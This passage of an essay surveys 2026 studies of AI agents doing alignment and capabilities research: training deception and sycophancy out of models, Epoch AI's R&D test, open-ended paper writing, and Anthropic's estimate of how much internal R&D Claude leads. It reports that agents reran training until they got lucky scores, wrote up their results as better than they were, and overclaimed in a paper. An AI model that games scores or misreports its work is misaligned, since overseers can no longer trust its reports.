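In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a broader task to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each one, five agents spent up to 48 hours trying to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could then look at the other agents' results and try again.

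The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is only 43%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. This made it harder for the agents to score well by exploiting a single test.

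For all ten behaviours, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen, and it usually held up in automated audits. The improvements carried over to larger models. On deception, a method the agents found on a two-billion-parameter model still worked on one 4.5 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

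But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On four of the problems, at least one human idea scored above zero without clearly damaging the model's general abilities. On those problems, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. At a rate of 150 attempts in 48 hours, that is about 27 attempts, compared with only about four human ideas per problem. So the researchers' ideas may well have been better on average, and the agents may have won because they could test theirs.

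Testing was also cheap. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time at $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

The results depend on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark for agents to optimise, and that good scores don't guarantee good behaviour in real use. Their check on general abilities was also loose, and could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten chosen methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

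In a more realistic test, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, they had closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is much more encouraging than the result with Claude Sonnet 4, though the agents were optimising for the same kind of audit used to score their work.

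Chen and colleagues also worry about harder failures that appear only after an AI system has worked for days. Testing a fix for such a failure could also take days, so agents could no longer try hundreds of ideas. The researchers think alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### What people can still steer

Five agents can produce 150 methods in 48 hours. A person who spent 20 minutes judging each one would need 50 hours, or more than six working days. Adding agents would lengthen the queue. So where a benchmark can score the methods, it makes little sense for a person to choose at every step, as janus did.

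A person might still help by choosing where the agents start. In the April study, each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers. But agents did worse when Wen and colleagues told them which steps to follow, and much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas for them in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but didn't work. These last two findings are less certain because they come from trials during development, but they suggest that ideas are more useful when agents can base each one on the results of the last experiment.

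The newsletter Import AI (2026) said that the only meaningful role people played in the April study was proposing research directions. That seems unfair to the people who chose the problem and built the test, but the August study suggests that people's role in proposing directions may also be shrinking. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups performed similarly. Agents without a human idea still had a survey of papers written by people, and agents with one could abandon it after a fair try. On well-studied problems, one expert's suggestion may add little to what is already in the literature.

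The agents didn't need very varied ideas either. On the problem of agreeing with users, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, and their scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues also tried having a model reject any proposal it rated too familiar, which automates what janus did by hand with dull continuations. On the two problems where they tried this, the winning methods became more novel than the researchers' ideas, by a model's ratings, and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the audits, one winning method did much better than before and the other did worse.

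Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, researchers could still use human-steered text generation before they design an evaluation, to think of failures that nobody measures yet or ways an agent might cheat on a test. They would need to do this only a few times per problem, so their reading speed wouldn't slow down every experiment. But somebody would have to judge whether a new benchmark measures honesty, for example, because no benchmark can settle that.

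### Harder standards and open questions

A company could use the same agents for capabilities research by replacing the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics, and the budget would probably be much larger. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several clearly scored tasks on which agents have already beaten human experts, including improving the training of a small language model.

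Agents did much worse when they had to match a recent human discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

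GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training and excluded improvements that didn't count. Claude Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training until they got a better score by chance, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. A person would therefore have to check everything the models reported, which would use up some of the time automation saves.

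Newer models that had probably learned the method from their training data didn't match it either, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. So the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they already had it. Someone using Loom to find ideas for such agents would run into the same problem.

Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Anthropic may therefore be able to achieve more internally than this result suggests. The restriction is also a way to keep a tool out of other people's capabilities research, which janus could not do once an early version of Loom was public. But it may be hard to restrict a model this way without hindering alignment research, since Chen's agents were inventing training methods too.

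Kirgis and colleagues tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions with no score to optimise. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Neither is mainly about making AI more capable, so the results are better evidence about open-ended research than about capabilities research in particular.

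The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had enough ideas at the beginning, when their hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ones. They ran into trouble later because they gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and never really started again. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that what it had failed to build couldn't exist. AI reviewers found many of the flaws the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

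The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and two projects are too few to show how often agents fail. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same problems.

Human steering seems more useful for deciding which experiments and ideas to pursue than for choosing each paragraph. Both Claude agents still had more than half of their model budget at the end, so a person who checked on them once a day could have told them to run a larger experiment or go back to an abandoned idea. That person would have needed good research taste to know which idea was worth retrying, but only a few hours to do the reading.

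The four studies set very different standards, so they are weak evidence that agents are better at alignment research than at capabilities research.

| Study | Problem | Clear score? | What the agents had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Weak-to-strong supervision | Yes | Four older methods that two people tuned for a week | 0.97 against 0.23 |
| Chen and colleagues | Ten measurable alignment failures | Yes | Untested ideas from up to eight hours of work | Agents ahead on all seven problems compared |
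| Owen and Bye | Training a model after its initial training | Yes | A recent published discovery | 15% of its gain from one model, no improvement from the other |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two open research questions | No | The standard of a leading conference | Both papers rejected |

Chen's agents mostly improved on techniques from the literature, which was enough to beat ideas that nobody had been allowed to refine. That would not have been enough in Epoch AI's test, which asked agents to match a recent discovery in capabilities research. To compare the two fields fairly, researchers would have to give agents the same kind of test in alignment.

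### How much research AI leads inside a company

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for the public to follow what AI companies do internally. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

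The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages in July and sorted them into categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of each task AI did. The result therefore depends on Claude's rating of its own contribution and on how well the records describe who did what.

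The 26% is also a single total, so it doesn't show which kinds of work Claude leads, or whether Claude does more for alignment or for capabilities. Claude might lead nearly all the debugging and choose none of the projects, which would mostly relieve a shortage of labour. Or it might lead about a quarter of every kind of work, in which case it would also supply ideas. Anthropic also measures how it divides its compute between AI development and safety research, but warns that this is a poor guide to effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models.

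Accounts differ on who chooses the direction. The news site The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. AISI says that people still set the priorities. Both could be true if agents make thousands of small decisions and people make the few that matter most.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information from Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to read it. If people with access to the data are this uncertain, outsiders shouldn't infer much from the 26%.

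Adding more agents may also speed up research less than expected. Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that standard economic models wrongly assume companies can divide AI research among any number of virtual researchers (his report is summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). One of Soares's readers had asked whether building AGI involves slow work that nobody can divide. Trammell's argument suggests that it does, in which case many more agents would bring dangerous systems closer by less than one might fear.

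A company could learn more by studying how its own models improved than by counting tasks or agents. If it trained a model with last year's methods on this year's chips, it would see how much of the year's improvement came from compute. It could then add the new methods one at a time and look up who or what proposed each, how long ago, and how many experiments it took to make it work. If most were old ideas that went untested until agents were available, that would be evidence that the company had been short of labour, whereas if most were new and worked after a few small experiments, it had more likely been short of ideas.
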